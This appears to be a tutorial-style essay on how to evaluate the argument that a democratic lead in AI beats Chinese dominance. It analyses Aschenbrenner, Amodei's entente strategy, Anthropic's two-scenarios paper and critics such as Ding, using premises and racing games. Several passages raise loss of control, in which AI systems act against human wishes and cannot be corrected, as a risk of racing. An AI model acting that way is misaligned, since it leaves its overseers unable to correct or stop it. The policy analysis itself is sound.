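# Is Authoritarian AI Dominance Worse Than Western Hegemony? How to Judge the Case for a Democratic Lead

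## What the claim says and where it came from

The comparative-risk reply, or "better us than the CCP" (Chinese Communist Party), is an argument about who should lead the world in advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Critics of American AI policy say that trying to stay ahead of every rival is a bid for hegemony, whatever its supporters call it. Defenders answer that some power will dominate AI, and that a democratic one would be less bad than the CCP.

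The policy in dispute is lead-seeking, which means getting and keeping a country or an alliance ahead of its rivals in advanced AI. It involves building data centers quickly, guarding the secrets of the companies that make the best models, and refusing to sell China the best chips. Hegemony is the dominance of one state or bloc over others, which lets it set terms the others have to live with. It ranges from leading an alliance whose members joined willingly to ruling by threat. The charge of hegemony is most serious where the leader holds a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals. The United States leads in AI today but cannot dictate to China, so the seriousness of the charge depends heavily on whether an ordinary lead would become a decisive one.

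Both sides also have to consider loss of control, in which AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot stop or correct them. "Better us than the CCP" is a comparison between two human rulers, but neither would rule if a hurried race ended in loss of control.

Even if the critics are right about motives and Washington does want hegemony, the reply still holds if hegemony by the CCP would be worse and there is no third option. Examples of American or Chinese misconduct are therefore not enough to settle whether the reply is correct.

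### How the reply took shape

Leopold Aschenbrenner gave an early and very full statement of the reply in his June 2024 essay series, *Situational Awareness*. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI smarter than people, until the company fired him that April. He later founded an AI investment fund that manages over $1.5 billion, according to a course page from Aalborg University.

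In the chapter *The free world must prevail*, Aschenbrenner starts from superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. A state with superintelligence would in effect have billions of automated scientists, who he thinks could make a century of military progress in less than a decade. He uses the 1991 Gulf War as an example of such a gap. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world. The American-led coalition had roughly equal numbers but weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced, and it won the ground war in 100 hours, with 292 dead against 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis. Aschenbrenner reasons that if AI compresses decades of research into a year or two, a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give an equally lopsided advantage. He expects that lead to be enough even against a country with nuclear weapons.

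The analogy is weak in one respect. The coalition that fought Iraq had already built its weapons in quantity, whereas a lead in AI is at first a lead in designs, which factories must then turn into weapons. Aschenbrenner admits that frictions could slow this process, but he argues that robots would soon build the factories too.

He worries that a dictatorship with this power might never end, since robot soldiers and police do not mutiny. He prefers democracy because he trusts systems that can discover and correct their own mistakes, not because he thinks its values are better. He writes that he does not know what the right values are. He also wants the lead for safety, because a country two years ahead can stop for six months to check that it can control what it is building, while a country two months ahead has to race. He would offer China a deal only when America is clearly going to win.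 The deal would promise noninterference in China's affairs and a share of the peaceful benefits in exchange for rules against the spread of dangerous AI.

The following month, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, published a much shorter version in The Washington Post. *Who will control the future of AI?* (2024) describes one future in which the United States and its allies spread AI's benefits, and another in which authoritarian states use AI to cement and expand their power. "There is no third option," Altman wrote. *Sam Altman issues call to arms* (Ma, 2024) lists the steps he wanted: tight security to protect the lead, far more data centers and power plants, a policy on AI exports and foreign investment, and new bodies to set global norms.

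Altman's sentence excludes both a rough balance of power between the two countries and an agreement under which both hold back. He has since moved some way from it, toward a third option. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking Washington to create international tools for deliberately slowing AI development. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), Altman said that OpenAI researchers had helped shape the petition, and he had talked with the White House about building such tools.

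### The entente strategy

The best-known plan for seeking a lead comes from Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay of October 2024, he proposed an "entente strategy", a phrase he took from a forthcoming paper by the research organization RAND. A coalition of democracies would secure its own supply of chips, build quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. Its lead would give it a stick, military superiority, and a carrot, a share in AI's benefits for any country that supported the coalition. As more countries accepted, the holdouts would become isolated, until even the worst of them were better off giving up the contest than continuing it. Amodei hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union fell and democracies had the upper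 hand.

The plan comes close to hegemony on the definition above, and critics aren't the only ones to use the word. The physicist Max Tegmark, who opposes the plan, writes in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that some people privately call it "hegemony" or "crush China". A sympathetic reader of Amodei, writing in Arena Magazine's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence*, described the essay's vision as perhaps including "the long-term hegemony of Western democracies".

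Aschenbrenner and Amodei both put the lead first and the bargain afterwards, but they differ on what happens to the CCP. Aschenbrenner would promise not to interfere with its rule. Amodei hopes that democracies will use better AI to win "the information war" by offering people in autocracies channels of information that their governments cannot block or monitor, and that this will gradually tilt the world towards democracy. The charge of hegemony is stronger against Amodei's version, because the leader there is trying to change how its rivals govern. A defender will say it is odd to call free information domination, but the CCP would disagree, and its view matters if the plan depends on its accepting a bargain.

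### A warning that includes democracies

Amodei returned to the subject in January 2026. *The Adolescence of Technology* asks who might use AI to seize power or make their power permanent. He ranks the candidates by severity and puts the CCP first. China is second only to the United States in AI, has an autocratic government, and already runs a high-tech surveillance state, which has used AI to repress the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in the country's west. He adds that he has no animus toward China and that the Chinese people are the most likely victims.

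Next on his list come democracies that are strong in AI. He ranks them above non-democratic countries that host large data centers, and above AI companies, including his own. Their inclusion is unusual in a defense of a democratic lead. His reason is that AI weakens an old protection. A government that wants to turn its army or its spies on its own citizens has always needed many people to go along, and some of them refuse, but AI tools need very few operators. He also notes that some democracies are already letting their safeguards erode.

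Amodei would arm democracies with AI and let them defend themselves with it however they like, so long as they do not come to resemble the autocracies they are defending against. He rules out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda altogether. He would allow fully autonomous weapons, but with great caution, because he fears that a handful of people could one day command an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation.

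He does not propose a halt because he thinks authoritarian countries would keep going even if every company in the democracies stopped, and he sees no way to make them stop. Instead, he proposes denying China chips. This would slow China by a few years, and the democracies could spend part of that time building AI more carefully. This is Aschenbrenner's argument for a comfortable lead, with chip restrictions as the means.

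Amodei considers a world in which several powers have strong AI and none can overpower the others, and he observes that each could still repress its own people, perhaps beyond any hope of revolt. If that outcome is also unacceptable, the democracies would need more than a lead that protects them. They would need enough power to change what happens inside China. That is further than a defender of the argument may want to go, and much closer to what critics accuse the democracies of wanting.

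Amodei softened the plan later in 2026. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he describes a coalition of sovereign states that the whole world would ideally join. But members would have to reject AI-powered repression, so the CCP could join only by giving up methods it now uses. Anthropic also made the case as a company in a May 2026 paper.

All these defenders have something to gain. When *The Adolescence of Technology* appeared, critics accused Anthropic of stoking fear to limit competition, and others pointed to its $200 million Pentagon contract, as The Decoder reported. Altman's company would benefit from the data centers he asked for, and Aschenbrenner now invests in AI. They can still be right, but their premises need support from people who do not profit from them.

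### The competition in late 2026

American companies have the best models. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with dozens of Chinese companies producing competitive models behind them. The size of the gap is less certain. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that from 2023 to late 2025 Chinese models trailed by seven months on average and never by less than four. A US government testing center put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind in April 2026, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months*. Estimates diverged after the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China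 Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks*. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz guessed six months in *On Kimi K3*. The gap was wide in one area that matters for security. NIST, the US standards agency, reported that when American and British government testers had models attack a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

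Headlines often give the gap between American and Chinese AI as a percentage, which makes it look tiny. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026) reports Stanford University's figure of 2.7% for March. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's figure of 6% for June, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, gave about 3% in October. These percentages compare test scores, and a gain of a few points can take months. In May 2026 Epoch AI compared the best models that anyone can download with the best closed ones and found an average gap of eight points on its index, or four months. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scores about 152 on that index, so the four-month gap was roughly 5% of its score. For an argument about decisive advantage, the gap in months is the better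 guide because it measures how long a leader has before its rival can do the same things.

The US and its allies limit sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines to China in order to lengthen that time. Amodei calls these export controls a major contributor to the American lead. In November 2026 they seemed to be working. New US rules restrict Chinese developers' access to data centers abroad, and OpenAI and Anthropic have tightened their defenses against distillation, the practice of training one model on another's output. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) links these measures to delays in important Chinese releases. Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it loses all overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation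 crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the possible gap at up to nine months.

But Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents and found increasingly sophisticated distillation of American models, which could undercut the chip limits, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026). Gul also notes that the food-delivery company Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips. Even the longest current estimate of the lead is well short of the two years Aschenbrenner called healthy. He thought a lead of a few months could be decisive if AI began to improve itself very fast, but he also said it would leave no margin for safety.

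### What it takes to judge the reply

A reader who works through the comparison in order should be able to say which premise the verdict rests on, and what evidence would overturn it. The steps are these:

1. Write the argument out premise by premise, so that evidence can count for or against each one.
2. Test whether any single power has to lead, and whether its lead would become decisive.
3. Predict what the CCP would do with a decisive advantage, at home and abroad.
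4. Ask the same about the United States, and hold the answer to the same standard.
5. Rank the possible outcomes, loss of control included, with attention to lock-in, the chance that a state of affairs becomes permanent or nearly so.
6. Add the options that a two-way choice leaves out, above all joint restraint, in which the United States and China both limit or delay the most dangerous AI development.
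7. Judge whether the two governments could reach such a bargain and keep it.
8. Find the points at which the argument asks for trust, and ask who has earned it.
9. Put rough numbers on the outcomes and see which of them change the answer.

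## Writing the argument out so that it can be tested

People who give the comparative-risk reply rarely state all of it. They say that if America does not lead in AI then China will, and they leave the listener to fill in the rest. The full argument has six premises:

1. Someone will build advanced AI soon.
2. One power will lead in it.
3. Only the United States with its allies, or China, can be that power.
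4. The lead will give its holder dominance, or something near it.
5. Dominance by the CCP would be worse than dominance by the United States and its allies.
6. Lead-seeking makes a democratic lead likelier, and by enough to outweigh what it costs.

The conclusion is that the United States and its allies should seek the lead. It follows only if the downsides in premise 6 include the loss of any better option that seeking the lead rules out. Premises 1 and 2 make up the inevitability premise, the assumption that advanced AI is coming soon and that one power will lead in it.

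The argument needs all six premises. If no one power leads, there is no dominant state to compare with another. If a lead does not bring dominance, a Chinese lead would be a setback that other countries could recover from. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that the countries that lost the race could then catch up, and would together be too strong to dominate. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of thinking.) Only premise 6 mentions a policy, so the other five could all be true without any policy following from them.

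Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give their own list of four assumptions behind the case for racing: AGI is feasible soon, whoever controls it first gains a decisive advantage, a nation's security depends on who that is, and some rival is racing or probably will. Their list is about national self-interest, so it does not need premise 5. A government that only wants to protect itself does not have to show that its own dominance would be better for the world. Anyone making the comparative-risk reply does have to show this, because the critics they are answering speak for the rest of the world as well as for Americans.

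Of the nine steps listed earlier, step 2 tests premises 1 to 4, steps 3 to 5 test premise 5, and steps 6 to 9 test premise 6.

Someone can defend the argument without being certain of every premise, just as people insure houses that will probably never burn down. But anyone who argues from a small chance of Chinese dominance also has to count the small chances of other disasters, including any that seeking a lead makes more likely.

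### Anthropic's two scenarios

Anthropic's policy paper *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership* (2026) is a good text to practice on because it is short and its writers know the subject well. The company released it on May 14, during President Trump's visit to China and while Congress was debating export controls, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*.

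In the first scenario, Washington closes the gaps in its controls. By 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's, and the lead is growing. The world economy runs on American AI, while Chinese AI companies sell to a small group of autocracies. The American lead attracts allies, who strengthen it further.

In the second scenario, Washington does not act. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China adopts AI faster than America does, in both its economy and its armed forces. Chinese military hackers get into more of the world's critical infrastructure. Huawei and Alibaba data centers spread through poorer countries because they are cheap and good enough.

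Anthropic wants the United States to tighten controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, including by ending smuggling and stopping Chinese developers from using American chips in foreign data centers. It also wants the government to punish distillation, make clear that it is illegal, and promote American AI abroad. Washington has since restricted the use of foreign data centers, as described in the previous section.

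The paper is more moderate in two passages than its critics sometimes suggest. Anthropic objects to the word "race" because it implies a finish line where one side wins for good, so it describes "an ongoing contest for advantage" instead. It also supports safety talks with Chinese experts, though it thinks the talks will go best if America is well ahead.

The table marks which premises the paper argues for and which it takes for granted.

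| Premise | What Anthropic does | What it offers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Advanced AI soon | Argues briefly | Steady gains from more computing power, AI's growing part in AI research, and the skill of its model Mythos Preview at finding security flaws |
| 2. One power leads | Assumes | A statement that "either democracies or authoritarian regimes" will shape the norms |
| 3. Only the US or China | Argues briefly | No third country has well-funded, talented labs chasing the frontier |
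| 4. A lead brings dominance | Argues in part | New military abilities reach the field "in weeks, not years", and a lead in AI speeds up research on other technologies |
| 5. CCP dominance worse | Argues one side | The CCP's record of surveillance, censorship and hacking, with no matching account of the United States |
| 6. Lead-seeking worth its costs | Argues that it works, and says little of costs | Evidence on chips, smuggling and distillation |

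The second scenario fits badly with premise 2. In it, America is still slightly ahead in models and China is ahead in using them, so neither country leads overall. The scenario also isn't one of CCP dominance. The introduction describes an "authoritarian triumph" in which China might even overtake America, but in the scenario Chinese models trail by a few months, close to where most estimates put them in late 2026. A reader may finish the paper convinced that Chinese dominance would be terrible without learning how bad rough parity would be.

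Most of the paper's evidence supports the first half of premise 6, that the policy would lengthen the lead. Anthropic cites an analysis that puts Huawei's output of computing power at 4% of the American chipmaker Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027, and a study estimating that tighter controls would give America about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. These figures make it plausible that the controls work. The paper also answers the objections that controls will push China to build its own chip industry and that scarcity will force Chinese developers to invent cleverer methods. Both objections concern whether the policy would succeed. The paper does not discuss the risks of success, such as what Beijing might do if it found itself two years behind. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, repeats a warning from FP Analytics, the research arm of Foreign Policy magazine, that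 if Chinese leaders come to believe American companies are near AGI, they might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage becomes durable.

### Ding's charge of dogma

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who studies how technologies spread, replied about two weeks later in his newsletter, ChinAI. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* compares the paper's position to religious doctrine, held with more confidence than the facts support. Ding lists seven assumptions that he considers unfounded. Some are about China, such as the claim that its developers depend on distillation, but the most important are about time.

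Amodei forecast in January 2025 that transformative AI would arrive in 2026 or 2027, and the paper now expects it by 2028. Ding objects that the predicted date keeps moving back. He also doubts that transformative AI would quickly change the balance of power. He has studied more than ten general-purpose technologies, and all of them took a long time to spread. Electricity took decades to transform armies, and did so more through communications, transport and logistics than through eye-catching weapons. If AI needs ten years or more to affect national power, the contest won't be decided within two years. The drawbacks of export controls, such as a Chinese chip industry that America can no longer put pressure on, would then matter more.

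Ding also disputes the second scenario, which depends on China adopting AI faster than America. He says China has usually been slow to spread new technology through its economy. It has giant cloud-computing companies, yet its businesses use the cloud at half the American rate.

The joke about arrival dates is less convincing now. In September, Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. One of Ding's readers had already objected that he barely considered this possibility. Ding grants that AI might differ from earlier technologies if it speeds up its own development. But he points to a team of three OpenAI engineers who built a software product without writing any code by hand, and who for a time spent every Friday cleaning up after the AI. An army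 or a national economy would have far more to reorganize. So premise 1 looks stronger than Ding allowed, but his doubts about premise 4 still stand.

The word "dogma" is harder to justify. Anthropic calls estimates of the American lead uncertain, says only that locking in a longer one "may be possible", and answers some objections. Ding is also judging a policy brief by the standards of research. A defender can add that governments have to act before they know when advanced AI will arrive. If they prepare for 2028 and it arrives in 2036, they will have imposed controls earlier than necessary, but if they prepare for 2036 and it arrives in 2028, they may never get the lead back. This is a good answer as long as the harm the controls do is small compared with what they protect. Premise 6 is about that comparison, and Ding is right that Anthropic says too little about it.

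Other critics questioned Anthropic's motives. *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, attributes Anthropic's paper to fear of cheaper Chinese competitors. That motive is plausible, and the newspaper has an obvious interest too. The article also complains that Anthropic did not call for dialogue, although the paper supports safety talks. Neither criticism bears on the six premises.

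### Are two scenarios too few?

The fourth assumption Ding identifies is that there are only two scenarios, which he calls a false dichotomy. An argument of the form "A or B, and B is intolerable, so A" is valid, but it does not establish A if there is a third option.

Anthropic's paper describes two scenarios. In one, Washington tightens its controls and pulls ahead. In the other, it leaves them as they are and loses its lead. The paper omits two other cases: Washington could tighten its controls and see China catch up anyway, or leave them as they are and keep its lead. Premise 6 depends just as much on these cases, because the value of a policy lies in the difference it makes. Both are plausible, since Meituan has already trained a large model entirely on Chinese chips, and American companies built their present lead while the loopholes were open.

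Other outcomes do not fit on this grid. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, observe that at most one side can win a race, that the winner need not be the United States, and that an AI beyond human control might prevail instead of either side. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, argued for working with China in response to an earlier post by Amodei.

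In fairness, Anthropic calls its scenarios hypothetical and says they illustrate how policy choices could shape 2028. It never says that nothing else could happen. A missing option also matters only if someone could bring it about and it would be better than the options presented, so a critic who calls the choice a false binary should offer a third option and some idea of how to reach it. Ding writes in a footnote that he would sketch more likely scenarios if he had unlimited time, but he doesn't sketch any.

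Four months after the paper, Amodei, who heads the company that wrote the two scenarios, proposed a policy that fits neither. He called for slowing the pace at which AI improves, in three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each leading company, with access like an employee's. Companies in democracies would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, the democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify that those governments were complying. Amodei has not given up on the lead, but he would use it to slow down. Bauschard notes that democratic companies could slow down only by as much as they are ahead of Chinese projects.

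### Lesser evil, best policy and rightful power

Writers on both sides often fail to distinguish three conclusions: that a democratic lead is the lesser evil, that seeking a lead is the best policy, and that the leader's power would be legitimate.

Suppose two armed bands operate near a village. One takes a tenth of the harvest. The other takes half and burns the houses of people who complain. Rule by the first band is clearly the lesser evil, but that does not mean the villagers should buy it more guns. The guns might provoke the other band into attacking at once, or the money might be better spent on a wall. Even if guns are the best use of the money, the first band still has no right to a tenth of the harvest.

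Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple game to show how the best policy can change while the lesser evil stays the same. Two countries each decide whether to race to AGI. On the view that favors racing, a country scores 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither races, 2 if both do, and 0 if only its rival does. Only the order of the scores is supposed to matter. Racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, since 4 beats 3 and 2 beats 0. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then lower the score for a two-sided race from 2 to 1, because haste makes catastrophe more likely, and the score for racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner may not gain dominance. Racing now gains nothing if the rival holds back, though it is still better than not racing if the rival races (1 against 0). In both versions a country would rather be the only one racing than the only one not racing, but in the second, whether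 it should race depends on what it expects its rival to do.

The philosophers Boris Babic and Brian Wong make a similar point in *Fortune* (2026) with the stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only if they cooperate, but each can catch a rabbit alone. If both are hunting the stag, or both are hunting rabbits, neither gains by switching alone, so each hunter's best choice depends largely on what they expect the other to do. A country can also seek a lead in more than one way. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the United States can preserve a general technological advantage over China without racing to superintelligence. Someone can therefore accept premise 6 for chip controls but reject it for a crash program to build superintelligence.

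Legitimacy is a separate matter. Buchanan and Keohane's *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* distinguishes normative legitimacy, which is having the right to rule, from sociological legitimacy, which is being widely believed to have that right. The charge of hegemony is mainly about normative legitimacy. Simmons's *Justification and Legitimacy* examines how a state's justification relates to its legitimacy, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* attributes to him the view that political authority can be morally justified without being legitimate. If that view is correct, there could be good moral reasons to want American dominance, given the alternative, even if the United States has no right to it.

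Anthropic does not address this gap when it writes that responsibility for AI's rules and norms should rest with democratically elected governments. An election can give a government authority over the people who vote in it, but people in Brazil and Indonesia don't vote for the American president. A defender might answer that other countries would consent by joining the coalition, which is a reasonable answer if they are free to refuse.

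The same gap appears on a smaller scale in a reply to Amodei's September essay. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that a commercial race makes the risks of AI more acute, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. Someone can agree with a policy and still object to the people who would be in charge of it. Similarly, the hegemony critique and the comparative-risk reply can both be correct, if American dominance would be illegitimate and Chinese dominance would be worse.

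### Errors to look for

The most common error is to treat a lead as dominance. Anthropic's paper treats staying ahead, a "commanding lead", "AI dominance" and an "overwhelming AI advantage" as the same thing. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump going further: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Bauschard, who agrees that the United States cannot simply stop, calls this an incomplete link chain, a term from competitive debating. He asks what the lead is in, how large it is and how long it will last. A useful check is to replace the word "lead" with a particular ability and a length of time. In Bauschard's example of a dangerous lead, China can attack American weapons and infrastructure through their software, and American systems cannot detect the attacks, counter them or recover. A four-month Chinese lead on coding tests does not sound like a threat to freedom. Critics make the same error when they treat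 a proposal for a one-year margin as a plan to rule the world.

A second error is to compare end states when the choice is between policies. Writers make this error when they describe a good future and a bad one and then recommend a policy without discussing how likely each policy is to lead to each future or what might go wrong on the way. Advocates of cooperation do this as often as advocates of a lead. In a stag hunt, both hunters would do better by hunting the stag together, but that doesn't show that either can rely on the other to turn up.

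To compare governments fairly, we also have to set their actual records side by side and ask what could stop each from doing worse. It is easy to compare an ideal democracy with an actual dictatorship instead, and a sign of this mistake is that the evidence for each side is of a different kind. Anthropic's paper describes China's side with facial recognition in Xinjiang and hacked companies, and the democratic side with AI systems "shaped by democratic values". Amodei avoided this mistake in January, when he put democracies second on his list of those who might misuse AI. Some critics make the reverse mistake and compare America's actual wars and surveillance programs with Beijing's official statements about peaceful cooperation.

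## Testing whether someone must lead

The inevitability premise combines three claims that need different evidence. The building claim is that someone will build advanced AI soon, whatever anyone does to prevent it. The rival claim is that if either the United States or China stops, the other will carry on. The single-leader claim is that their competition will end with one power in the lead rather than in rough parity.

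History offers some evidence on the building claim and the rival claim, because governments and scientists have held back from other technologies. It offers less on the single-leader claim, which depends on how fast AI can improve itself and how fast rivals can copy it. Someone who is certain that AI will be built and that China will never stop can still doubt that a single leader will emerge.

### Technologies the world left alone

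*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists valuable technologies that people have slowed or left alone out of concern for safety or ethics, including nuclear power, geoengineering, human cloning and a good deal of medicine. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacteria kill about 500,000 people a year. These cases are evidence against the common assumption that somebody will build any technology that is useful and possible. Grace also thinks the economic pressure to build things is weaker than people suppose. For example, Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mold affected bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, at a time when bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

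In *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay on the legal site Verfassungsblog, Matthijs Maas adds many military examples. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned "death dust", a radiological weapon. Governments started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programs and gave up most of them.

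Much of this is weaker evidence against the building claim than it seems. Most countries that considered building nuclear weapons decided against it, but nine countries have them today. Nobody built Teller's giant bomb, but the great powers already had hydrogen bombs and lost little by not having it. Some of Maas's cases may not involve restraint. He attributes the decline of electric cars after the 1900s to a taste for touring and a feeling that combustion engines were more masculine, but the batteries of the time were also poor.

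Maas accepts that motives are hard to establish. He also thinks people undercount restraint, because they remember the weapons governments built but forget the plans governments dropped. He warns in a later essay, *No True Scotland*, against throwing out historical cases until no evidence could count against a theory. The cases most worth keeping are those in which a technology was valuable and people had good reason to think it would work and no easy substitute for it.

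Editing the genes of human embryos, known as germline editing, comes fairly close. Children inherit the changes, so a country that used it widely might gain a lasting advantage. Yet Grace observes that hardly anyone pursues it, and that countries held back without explicitly coordinating. After the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls, a Chinese court sent him to prison. So China has enforced restraint on a technology that might have made it more competitive.

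But the comparison with AI is imperfect. Scientists have had CRISPR, the tool that made precise editing practical, only since 2012, so for most of the decades in which the restraint held, they could not have done much editing anyway. An edited child also takes 20 years to grow up, whereas a company can sell a better AI model as soon as it is ready.

That difference matters under Maas's own explanation of why restraint has worked. Restraint was easier when a technology took a long time to develop and earned no profit before it was finished, when one institution controlled the research, and when the public disliked the idea. AI companies make money from each new model, and control is spread across dozens of companies in two countries. Maas concludes that these conditions are absent or weaker for AI.

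AI is easier to restrain in one respect, because training the best models takes enormous numbers of chips. *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), an article in Foreign Affairs, puts American companies' share of the world's AI computing power at roughly 70% and Chinese companies' share at around 10%, so two governments could limit most of it if they wanted to. (The same figures support the assumption that only the United States or China could lead, since everyone else combined has about a fifth.) But such limits become less effective as developers learn to get the same results with less computing power. Alvin Graylin reports in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that small Chinese models that run on an iPhone now perform about as well as the best models of a year ago.

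Some technologies may also be easier to avoid than others because fewer paths lead to them. Matt Clancy, who writes about research on innovation, notes that people explore the vast range of possible inventions haphazardly, so luck may decide which ones get an early lead and keep it. But he adds that if only a few designs are any good, inventors who start in different places will find the same ones. AI looks more like the second case, since companies in two rival countries keep producing similar systems within months of each other.

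The claim is that AI will arrive soon, so a long delay would refute it even if AI eventually arrived. The historical record suggests that such a delay is possible, but not that it is likely, given how much money is at stake and how many companies are trying to build AI. Governments would also have to act very soon, because by late 2026 AI was already speeding up its own development, by Amodei's account.

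### When one side stops

The Soviet biological weapons program is the strongest counterexample to the idea that restraint will be mutual. President Nixon ended America's offensive program in 1969. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons but does not provide for routine inspections. The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its program and hid much of it inside a civilian pharmaceutical organization. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992.

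The United States stopped and the Soviet Union sped up, as the rival claim predicts. But cheating did not make the Soviet Union dominant, and the United States had given up little because it had nuclear weapons. A rival that would cheat is a serious threat only if it would gain from cheating, and those who expect AI to be decisive think it would gain a great deal.

Other rivals have cooperated. Bill Drexel (2026) points out in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* that nobody in 1945 could have predicted that Washington and Moscow would later support test bans, inspections and limits on the spread of nuclear weapons while still competing bitterly. Drexel works at the Hudson Institute, a hawkish Washington think tank, and wants America to lead, but he also thinks rivals cooperate on dangerous technology when it suits them both.

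Grace uses a simple game to show when that would be so. Two players each decide whether to build a weapon. Building uses up 1 unit, and a player who builds alone takes the other's 10. Each player is then better off building, whatever the other does. Now suppose that if anyone builds, there is a 50% chance of a disaster in which both players lose 10. A player who builds alone now loses 1 unit on average, so it is better to hold back if the other player does. But if the other player builds, holding back means losing 10 and building means losing only 6 on average, so it is better to build too.

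By the same arithmetic, a player should always build if the chance of disaster is below 45%, never build if it is above 90%, and copy the other player if it is in between. Grace says that her numbers are made up, and one of them favors racing because it makes extinction no worse than losing to a rival. If extinction is ten times worse, the lower threshold falls from 45% to about 8%. The upper threshold stays at 90% because a second builder adds no danger in this game, although in reality two hurried projects would probably be more dangerous than one.

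The case for racing therefore depends heavily on what the rival would do, across a wide range of estimates of the danger. People who put the danger at 2% can favor racing whatever China does, but people who put it at 20% need to know whether China would stop. Beijing needs to know the same about Washington. Grace concedes that holding back may make no sense against a rival who is wrong about the danger and racing regardless.

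The evidence on whether China is racing is mixed. In September, the Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) described the United States and China as racing to build more powerful models while voicing concerns of their own. Dan Wang (2025) writes in *2025 letter*, his annual essay on China and technology, that Chinese companies have been more interested in putting AI into robots and production lines than in building superintelligence. Graylin adds that after Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips, Beijing made its companies seek approval to buy them. A government racing all-out would probably have let its companies buy as many as they could, though Beijing may be protecting its own chipmakers.

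### How a lead could grow

Most technological leads shrink as rivals learn from the leader. An AI lead could grow instead, because AI can do AI research. A better model helps its makers build the next one sooner, and the next one speeds up their research even more.

Suppose a new system makes its owner's research ten times faster, and a rival builds an equally good one eight months later. In those eight months the leader does 80 months' worth of research at the old pace. Once the rival has its own system, its research speeds up too. It is still eight months behind, but those eight months now cover a much bigger difference in ability. If the system only doubles the speed of research, the leader does 16 months' worth in the same time. So the size of a future lead depends as much on this speedup as on today's gap.

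Computing power could add to the effect. American companies have about seven times as much as Chinese companies, according to the Foreign Affairs figures. They can therefore run more experiments and more copies of an AI researcher at once. A Chinese rival might need longer than eight months to reach the same point, and might still progress more slowly afterwards. Better models also attract more customers, whose money pays for more chips.

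Amodei's September report that AI is increasingly building the next generation of AI suggests that this process has started. If it were already helping the leader more than its rivals, the gap between American and Chinese models should be widening. Up to the middle of 2026 it was not. CAISI (2026), the US government center that put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind, found that the American lead had held fairly steady at around that length. On cyberattack skills, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best models anyone can download trailed closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. (UK AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute, and the two recent downloadable models it tested are both Chinese.)

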